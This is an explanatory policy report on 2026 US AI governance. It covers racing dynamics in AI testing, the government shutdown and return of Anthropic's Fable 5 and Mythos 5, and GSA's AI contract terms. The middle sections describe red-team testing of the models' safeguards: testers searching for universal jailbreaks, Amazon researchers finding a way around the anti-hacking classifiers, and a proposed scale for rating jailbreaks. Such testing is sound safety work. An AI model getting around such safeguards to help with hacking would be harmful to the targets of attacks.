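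Companies also had reasons to hesitate. By the end of July, the administration had not explained how to join or how it would protect what companies submitted. A 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyber threats with the government, but it was due to expire on 30 September. K&L Gates also warned that the law might not cover reports sent through a university's platform.

Alex Stamos, a security expert, objected to putting the Treasury in charge. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this role to CISA and that the government should restaff the agency instead. His argument is strong because CISA has relationships with companies in every sector, while the Treasury's are mainly with banks. But CISA had lost about a third of its staff and could hardly have taken on the whole job by July.

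### Whether competition shortens testing

The companies that wanted 14 days instead of 90 were worried about delay. According to a common theory, a developer that holds back a model for another month of tests may lose customers to rivals that release theirs in the meantime. That risk disappears if every developer has to wait the same month.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

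Suppose the leading team is ahead of its rival in capability by *L*, and both teams know it. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It then expects a value of about *s* − *L*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most *L*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), that limit is 0.2. Halving the enmity raises it to 0.4. A minimum safety level that bound every team would prevent the rival from winning by reducing safety.

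Real competition between AI companies is less extreme than in the theoretical model, which has one race with one winner. Companies release new products every few weeks and can win back a customer they lost last month. The theory is still useful because it predicts that a developer with a large lead can be more cautious than one with a rival close behind.

Anthropic's behaviour fits this to some extent. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The theory predicts that competition will erode commitments like these, which bind only one company. Two months after dropping them, Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that was well ahead of its rivals' in hacking, and it withheld the model from the public. But dropping a promise to pause is not the same as testing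 a particular model for less time, and Anthropic had other reasons to withhold Mythos Preview, including the harm it might do.

OpenAI also slowed down without a rule requiring it. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that statement, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models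 that same week. OpenAI therefore accepted some delay despite close competition, but its length is unknown because OpenAI never published the original release date.

Google's pace is the best-known sign of pressure in the other direction. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. This is weak evidence of shorter testing, because a company can test several models at once, and a model that differs only slightly from the last may need fewer new tests.

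The dispute over the order is more revealing, because a 90-day rule for everybody should not have bothered companies much if they feared only losing customers to one another. One explanation is that the rule was voluntary, so a company that took part could still lose customers to one that refused. Another is that the rule would not have covered Chinese and open-weight developers in any case. Companies also lose revenue when they all wait, even if none loses customers to another. All of this supports the claim that competition makes companies want short reviews, but none of the cases from 2026 shows a developer cutting its own tests short because customers were waiting.

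### What 14, 30 and 90 days would mean

At four models in 49 days, Google would release about 30 models a year. If every one of them needed a government review of the full length, the number under review at any time would be the rate of release multiplied by the length of the window:

| Window | Google models under review at once | Reviews possible in a year, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 1.1 | 26 |
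| 30 days | 2.4 | 12 |
| 90 days | 7.3 | 4 |

Even with a 14-day window, officials could not keep up with Google by reviewing one model at a time. Several teams reviewing different models at once could keep up, and Google would then release models as often as it would without review, but each a month later. A 90-day window would be a much bigger problem, because by the time a model came out, Google would have about seven newer ones waiting, and customers would be buying something it had long since improved on.

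These figures are upper limits, because the order covers only models above the hacking threshold and 30 days is the maximum. Some of Google's four models may not qualify, and officials could review closely related ones together.

A review window also shortens a closed model's lead over open-weight ones. Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score on Sebastian Raschka's index of general ability on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same. If Anthropic had waited another 14 days, its lead would have been 50 days, and after another 30 it would have been 34. With another 90 days, Fable 5.1 would have come out on 30 November, 26 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro. This calculation assumes that the wait would have begun only when Fable 5.1 was otherwise ready. A developer loses less time if it submits a model while still running its own tests, but the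 officials at the August meeting preferred models that were nearly finished.

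## The release, shutdown and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared the model's hacking ability. Nine weeks later, on 9 June 2026, it released a model of the same class to the public. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access three days after that, and nobody outside Anthropic could use the public version again until 1 July.

### One model sold as two products

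Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. These are mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

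A week earlier, Anthropic had written that nobody had built safeguards that stop attackers without also stopping professional security testers. Fable 5 did not solve that problem. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which made the model much less useful to security testers as well as attackers. Between April and June, the company seems to have decided that it could release a Mythos-class model if the public version was poor at security work.

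Good evidence suggested that the safeguards were strong. Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 refused every one-message request for help with a cyberattack, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

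Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief round of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days.

### Why Anthropic released it in June

Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The testing supports this, and Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release a Mythos-class model once it had strong enough safeguards.

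Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It could have spent another month narrowing them, so confidence in the safeguards does not explain why it released the model so quickly.

Customer demand is the most likely reason for the hurry. Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and planned to ration the model among subscribers until it had more computing capacity. Most of these customers wanted it for ordinary work. The payments company Stripe reported that in early tests Fable 5 took a day to make a change to a huge codebase that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic had also kept skills like these from the public when it withheld Mythos Preview. However, its statement about demand was a forecast, and it did not say that customers' requests had set the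 release date.

Competition may also have mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking, had been generally available since April. Withholding a model protects fewer people and loses more customers once a rival sells a similar one. This explanation fits the timing, but Anthropic did not mention it as a reason, and the company said Fable 5 was ahead of other models on nearly every benchmark it had tested.

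The evidence is weakest for a connection with Anthropic's planned share sale. The company had filed confidential paperwork for the sale just over a week before the launch, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a successful release would have given Anthropic more revenue to show investors. However, Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and a company about to sell shares also has a reason to avoid a public failure. Anthropic later said its new data rule had "real costs for us with customers", which suggests that revenue was not its only aim.

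### The shutdown on 12 June

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 to look for software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon was selling Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, so it had a commercial reason to keep the model available.

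Accounts of the next day differ on how much warning Anthropic received. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Both accounts can be true if the 1 p.m. call followed earlier conversations.

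Politico's account, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), relies mainly on officials. They said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believed they had "proof". Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

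The 90 minutes applied to this informal demand. The legal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

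Anthropic may have believed it already had the government's agreement. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that is right, one part of the government stopped the model three days after another part had cleared it.

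Access then returned in stages:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Organisations that had Mythos Preview | Everyone |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Organisations on a government-approved list, and Anthropic's foreign employees | No customers |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn; Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government | Licence requirement withdrawn |
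| 1 July | Access restored | Everyone |

### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still export freely. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in it:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
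- The export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds require an export of something the law covers. This was the order's weak point, because foreign customers used Fable 5 remotely and never received its weights or code.

In advisory opinions on similar cases in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked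 this power, though legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

Treating the model itself as controlled technology was also new. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item.

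Another difficulty was that the order applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer or a British hospital worker, although the second ground concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. The department could answer that only a worldwide rule would work, because a spy would not use an account registered to Chinese military intelligence. But a spy could also use an account in an American's name, and the order did not restrict Americans.

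Two Republican and two Democratic House members raised some of these problems in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the act's rules on consulting other agencies and notifying the public before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June.

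### The customer's lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under several laws, including the 2018 act.

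Legion dropped the case after the models came back, so no judge ruled on whether remote use of a model counts as an export. The department can therefore make the same argument again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

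Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It called the order a misunderstanding and told reporters it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving it. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and a third case might have ended the talks, its quickest way to get the models back. It also accepted, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law.

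### Whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials had some reason for alarm, because only its safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anyone who could get around them completely would have the hacking ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Amazon had found a weakness within days, and British testers had made progress towards a more serious one before the launch. Officials could not know on 12 June how much further an intelligence service might get, and a short pause while they found out would have been defensible.

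The finding turned out to be minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Kimi could write this code, the order did not keep this particular ability from China.

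Anthropic wanted this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, shared its assessment. She saw a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that they concerned defensive security work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Officials have not published the NSA's assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency saw something more serious.

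On Sunday 14 June, more than 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the administration to lift the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by Tuesday. The first signers included people from Adobe and Nvidia. The signers wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They also thought it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools from Americans while Chinese models were "only months behind".

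These two arguments are in tension, because defenders who have equally good alternatives lose little when they lose access to one model. The arguments work better if each applies to a different model. Other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, so removing it achieved little. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Stamos told reporters that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

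Even so, defenders probably lost less than the letter implied. Fable 5 blocked so much security work that specialists joked about it on launch day, as the letter's signers noted. Project Glasswing members who lost Mythos 5 could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the older model or somewhat stronger.

The critics had a better argument about the long term. If developers expect the government to remove any model that can find flaws, they may train their models not to find them, and defenders would lose capabilities they already use. Moussouris thought any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. Anthropic's eventual fix partly supports her view, because it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

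### Why the government lifted the controls

Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation in both letters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his 26 June letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. His 30 June letter listed three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government.

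Anthropic's account of its side of the agreement is more specific. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The company also promised officials:

- earlier access to models that make a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
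- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research

There was also plenty of outside pressure by late June. The exemption came three days after Legion sued and on the four House members' deadline for answers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. This is a sensible criticism of the policy but a less convincing explanation for the timing, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi were just as available on 12 June.

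The talks began before any of this pressure. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day from 12 June, and on 15 June, the day after the security specialists published their letter, they were already negotiating a solution at the Commerce Department. Fable 5 also came back later than Mythos 5 despite having far more customers, which suggests that users in general had little influence. The specialists may have had more, because the first organisations to regain access were cyber defenders and companies that run important infrastructure, whose work the letter had emphasised. However, officials could also vet these customers most easily.

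Anthropic's undertakings are therefore the only documented reason for the reversal, and the government made the reversal conditional on them. They seem unlikely to have been enough on their own. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and described its promises as partly a continuation of that work. The new classifier fixed a weakness that the company considered harmless. For such modest concessions to end the dispute, officials must have become less worried about the models or more worried about the harm of restricting them. The criticism may have contributed to either change, but no official has publicly said that it did.

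Companies and governments also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. At the time of the return, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have made the two sides' dispute on 12 June more precise, though most of the companies drafting it make or sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate.

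### What the withdrawal left for customers

After the controls were withdrawn, Lutnick could still reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion and was hardly neutral, but the letter's wording supports its reading.

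The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 without a licence requirement. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on access for the other members of Glasswing, in the United States and abroad. The company had planned to expand access in consultation with the government even before the order.

The shutdown exposed a gap in business customers' contracts. Suppliers usually compensate customers for short outages, and a very long outage may allow a customer to end the contract, but the 18-day shutdown fell between the two. Spencer Fane advised customers to negotiate terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including prompt notice, lower fees and help moving to another model.

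Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that if a restricted model came back with the licence requirement still in force, companies might have to keep foreign employees from using it even indirectly, for example through an internal tool that sends it requests automatically. A multinational company would then need to know the nationality of everyone who used such a tool. Many companies would probably find it easier to stop using the model.

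## Discounted AI for civilian agencies and the GSA contract clause

Most civilian agencies could not get Mythos in the spring of 2026, but they could buy ordinary chatbots for about $1 or less per agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each agreed to such a price in August 2025 with GSA, the government's central buyer. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were charging agencies by usage, and GSA had issued new rules for AI contracts.

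### How the OneGov deals work

Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices and terms directly with technology suppliers so that agencies don't have to negotiate their own. Agencies can order on those terms through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of existing contracts. OpenAI's current offer is also available from the company, resellers and cloud marketplaces. The first offers were cheap enough to avoid another delay, because federal rules let agencies make very small purchases without collecting competing quotes. Agencies still needed a product with security approval.

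The first offers were promotions with an end date:

| | First price | Start | End | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | $1 per agency | 6 August 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Half-price tokens until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | $1 | 12 August 2025 | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40% off tokens |
| Google (Gemini) | $0.47 per agency | 21 August 2025 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | None announced |

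The starting dates come from Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), which gives Anthropic's price as $1 per agency. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as $1 per user. The difference could be many thousands of dollars for a large department, but either price was tiny compared with the usual one. Google's offer also includes 20% off its cloud services (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*), so the cheap chatbot may partly be a way to sell cloud computing.

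Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that agencies using OpenAI's new deal pay no access fee and make no spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's website lists three more terms. OpenAI must give the government "most-favored" pricing protection, which normally means no comparable customer gets a better price. It must also share data on usage and savings, and the two sides will assess progress after a year.

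Anthropic's replacement deal, which GSA announced on 27 October, also has no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA had suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI service eight months earlier, after Trump's order. The deal gave civilian agencies a wider choice of Claude products while the Pentagon still excluded them.

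### Use and savings

GSA's reported savings from the whole OneGov programme exceeded $1.6 billion in August (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). By September they were nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, an average of $400 each.

Token Runner points out that GSA calculated the $1.4 billion in savings itself, against list prices, and that nobody has audited the figure. The method assumes that agencies would otherwise have paid full price, but many would have bought less or nothing. The figure is therefore better evidence of the size of the discount than of what agencies would otherwise have spent.

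There is less evidence of how much agencies use the models. OpenAI said in September that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT through the existing agreements, but it did not say how many used it regularly. Signing up cost an agency only $1, so the number of agencies that signed up would not measure demand. The new deals are a better test of demand because agencies now pay for each use.

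### The cost for an agency with 10,000 staff

OpenAI's published licence fee is $15 per user per month, which the company is waiving for governments. The cost of tokens depends on how much people use the models. Suppose the average employee uses $10 worth a month at the usual price, an invented figure for the sake of the example:

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2025 offer | $1 per agency | $1 |
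| Licence at the published price | 10,000 × $15 × 12 | $1.8 million |
| Tokens at the usual price | 10,000 × $10 × 12 | $1.2 million |
| The same tokens under OpenAI's new deal | 50% off | $600,000 |
| Tokens with the same list price from Anthropic | 40% off | $720,000 |

When the first offer ended, this agency's bill rose from $1 to $600,000 a year. That is still a fifth of the $3 million it would pay if it owed both the licence fee and the full price of the tokens.

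Changing supplier also takes staff time. If each employee spent two hours learning a new tool, and an hour of work costs the agency $60, the change would cost $1.2 million. A rival that charged 10% less than OpenAI would save the agency $60,000 a year, so the agency would need 20 years to recover that cost.

If OpenAI's discount ends in December 2028 but Anthropic's does not, the agency would pay $3 million a year if it stayed or $720,000 a year if it moved, and would recover the cost of moving in just over six months. OpenAI could charge this agency somewhat more than a rival without losing it, but could not return to full price while a rival still offered a large discount. An agency that had built its own software around one model would be in a weaker position, because to move it would have to retest that software and perhaps rewrite it.

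### Whether the near-free offers were a good bargain

The best argument for the offers is that they made trials cheap. An agency could have bought all three products for as little as $2.47 and compared them on its own work. GSA could also bargain on behalf of millions of employees and get terms that a small agency could not, such as OpenAI's promise on pricing. That promise is limited, because OpenAI sets the list price from which it deducts 50% and can raise that price for every customer at once.

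Critics think the government will pay for the discounts later. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared the offers with the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, and argued that such gifts have a price. In October Wilkinson described agencies as already struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing". The comparison is a fair warning about prices, but three competing companies made the AI offers within about two weeks of one another, so an agency that tried more than one had an alternative if its supplier raised prices.

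The offers probably hurt smaller suppliers more, since few of them could sell a product for $1 while they waited for paying customers. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, according to Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026). Large suppliers can also win work without competing for it. Wilkinson's article mentions a sole-source award that the Department of Health and Human Services gave Anthropic, though the award may have been unrelated to the $1 offer.

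Charging by use makes it easier to leave a supplier, because an agency with no minimum purchase can stop ordering. It also makes budgets harder to plan. The research firm Gartner complained that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. In the example above, 200 programmers who each used an extra $500 worth of tokens a month would double the agency's bill.

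### The OMB memoranda

GSA negotiates prices, but agencies must also follow OMB's policies on using and buying AI, which are in three memoranda:

- M-25-21, from April 2025, covers use. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, and to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before using them. These are systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety.
- M-25-22, also from April 2025, covers buying. It tells agencies to favour American AI, protect their data and avoid lock-in by making sure they can move that data to another supplier.
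- M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Its two "Unbiased AI Principles" are truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

M-25-22 protects an agency's data better than it protects its budget. Exporting years of conversations makes it easier to switch suppliers, but the agency would still have to retrain its staff, and a supplier can still end a discount.

### GSA's first draft

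On 6 March 2026 GSA posted a draft clause that would turn much of this policy into contract terms. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have to let the government use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which is close to what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but GSA added that this did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights.

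The draft would therefore have overridden a supplier's usage policy, and probably any filters that block incoming requests, but not refusals a model learned in training. If GSA had kept this wording, an agency could have argued in June that Anthropic had to turn off the classifiers that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking.

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft came a week after the government's break with Anthropic. The dispute may have influenced the wording, but it probably did not prompt the draft. GSA dated the draft February 2026, and Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that the agency first circulated a version in January.

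GSA was also stricter than OMB on foreign technology. OMB had told agencies to favour American AI, but GSA wrote that contractors "must use only American AI Systems" and barred "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

Some of the draft dealt directly with lock-in. Suppliers had to let agencies export their data in open formats, and the export had to be complete enough for agencies to rebuild the data in another system. Suppliers also had to make a reasonable effort to keep an old model running for 30 days alongside a major new version, so that agencies could compare the two. For a company that releases models as often as Google does, this could mean running several versions at once.

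Contractors quickly objected to the draft. Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, list the contractors' main complaints as its broad scope, the unlimited licence and the ban on foreign components, which covered even open-source data and research. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), also noted that the draft did not mention suppliers' standard commercial terms, which Schedule contracts usually include.

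GSA had allowed only two weeks for comments and planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts in an update that spring. After the complaints, it extended the comment deadline to 3 April and dropped the clause from the update.

### The June revision

GSA published a second draft on 17 June, held a listening session on 14 July and took comments until 3 August. This time the clause covered only large language models that process government data. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* explains that the clause exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including protection for a contractor's existing data and a chance to fix problems before GSA ends a contract.

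The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the government's narrower licence and the use of a risk assessment instead of a ban on foreign AI, but still wanted a clearer scope and more time to comply. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) warned that the duties had become "far more detailed and enforceable" for companies the clause still covered.

GSA received more than 75 comments, and many of the companies that commented wanted the responsibility to fall on someone else. Palantir, which builds products on other companies' models, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that it should answer for models it does not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue one for the whole government. BSA, which represents software makers, wanted to limit the clause to model developers. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs,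 wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the company objected that a developer who publishes an open model may never see government data.

These positions conflict, but each company had a point. Palantir cannot retrain another company's model, and the publisher of a free model cannot report a breach on a customer's computers. The June draft required contractors to pass duties on to the companies in the supply chain according to their roles, even if those companies could not carry them out.

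Civil-liberties groups were more worried about politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology raised the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern in a joint letter.

### The version in force

GSA released the final wording at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert, describes the changes in detail. The table compares the three versions:

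| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Permitted uses | "any lawful Government purpose", with no refusals under supplier policy | A narrower licence | The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service |
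| Government data | The government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; suppliers may not train models on its data | The same, with protection for the contractor's existing data | More protection for contractors' data, and for records that reveal how the government works |
| Foreign components | Banned | Risk assessment | Restrictions on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open technology |
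| Open-source components | No exception | Publishers could inherit duties they could not carry out | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models or open-source components |
| Bias | A "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | No "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours for a confirmed or suspected security incident, then daily updates | 72 hours | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |

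GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle. Contractors now have to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that only publishes a model should have no duties under the clause. GSA conceded less to Palantir, since the main contractor remains responsible for the clause but only has to use "best efforts" when choosing and overseeing its subcontractors.

Open-weight models are still at a disadvantage. A model counts as "fully open" only if its developer publishes its code and training data as well as its weights, and most leading developers of open models do not. A contractor that wants to offer a Chinese open-weight model is therefore still subject to the rules on foreign control. An American model such as Amazon Ergo should be easier to offer.

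The new protection for "government usage context" came largely from Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had commented on the Anthropic dispute. Under the test she proposed at the July session, information qualifies if it exists because the government used a model and it reveals how the government works. Records can qualify together even if none of them reveals anything alone. For example, a log might show that an agency's investigators had suddenly started asking about one industry, which could expose an investigation even if each question was harmless.

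Will reported that GSA had made some terms stricter. GSA now "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", whereas the June terms let it suspend use only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The clause also now explicitly covers document tools, although the June terms exempted common products such as word processors. But GSA capped the contractor's cost of shutting down a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the value of the affected order.

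### What critics still dispute

Reactions to the final clause were mostly positive. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" when asked about the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop the principles entirely, because Trump's order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow them. Contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request.

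GSA also kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported tests for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared an official could still use the clause to push a supplier towards a political agenda, though he saw "less opportunity for political weaponization" than before.

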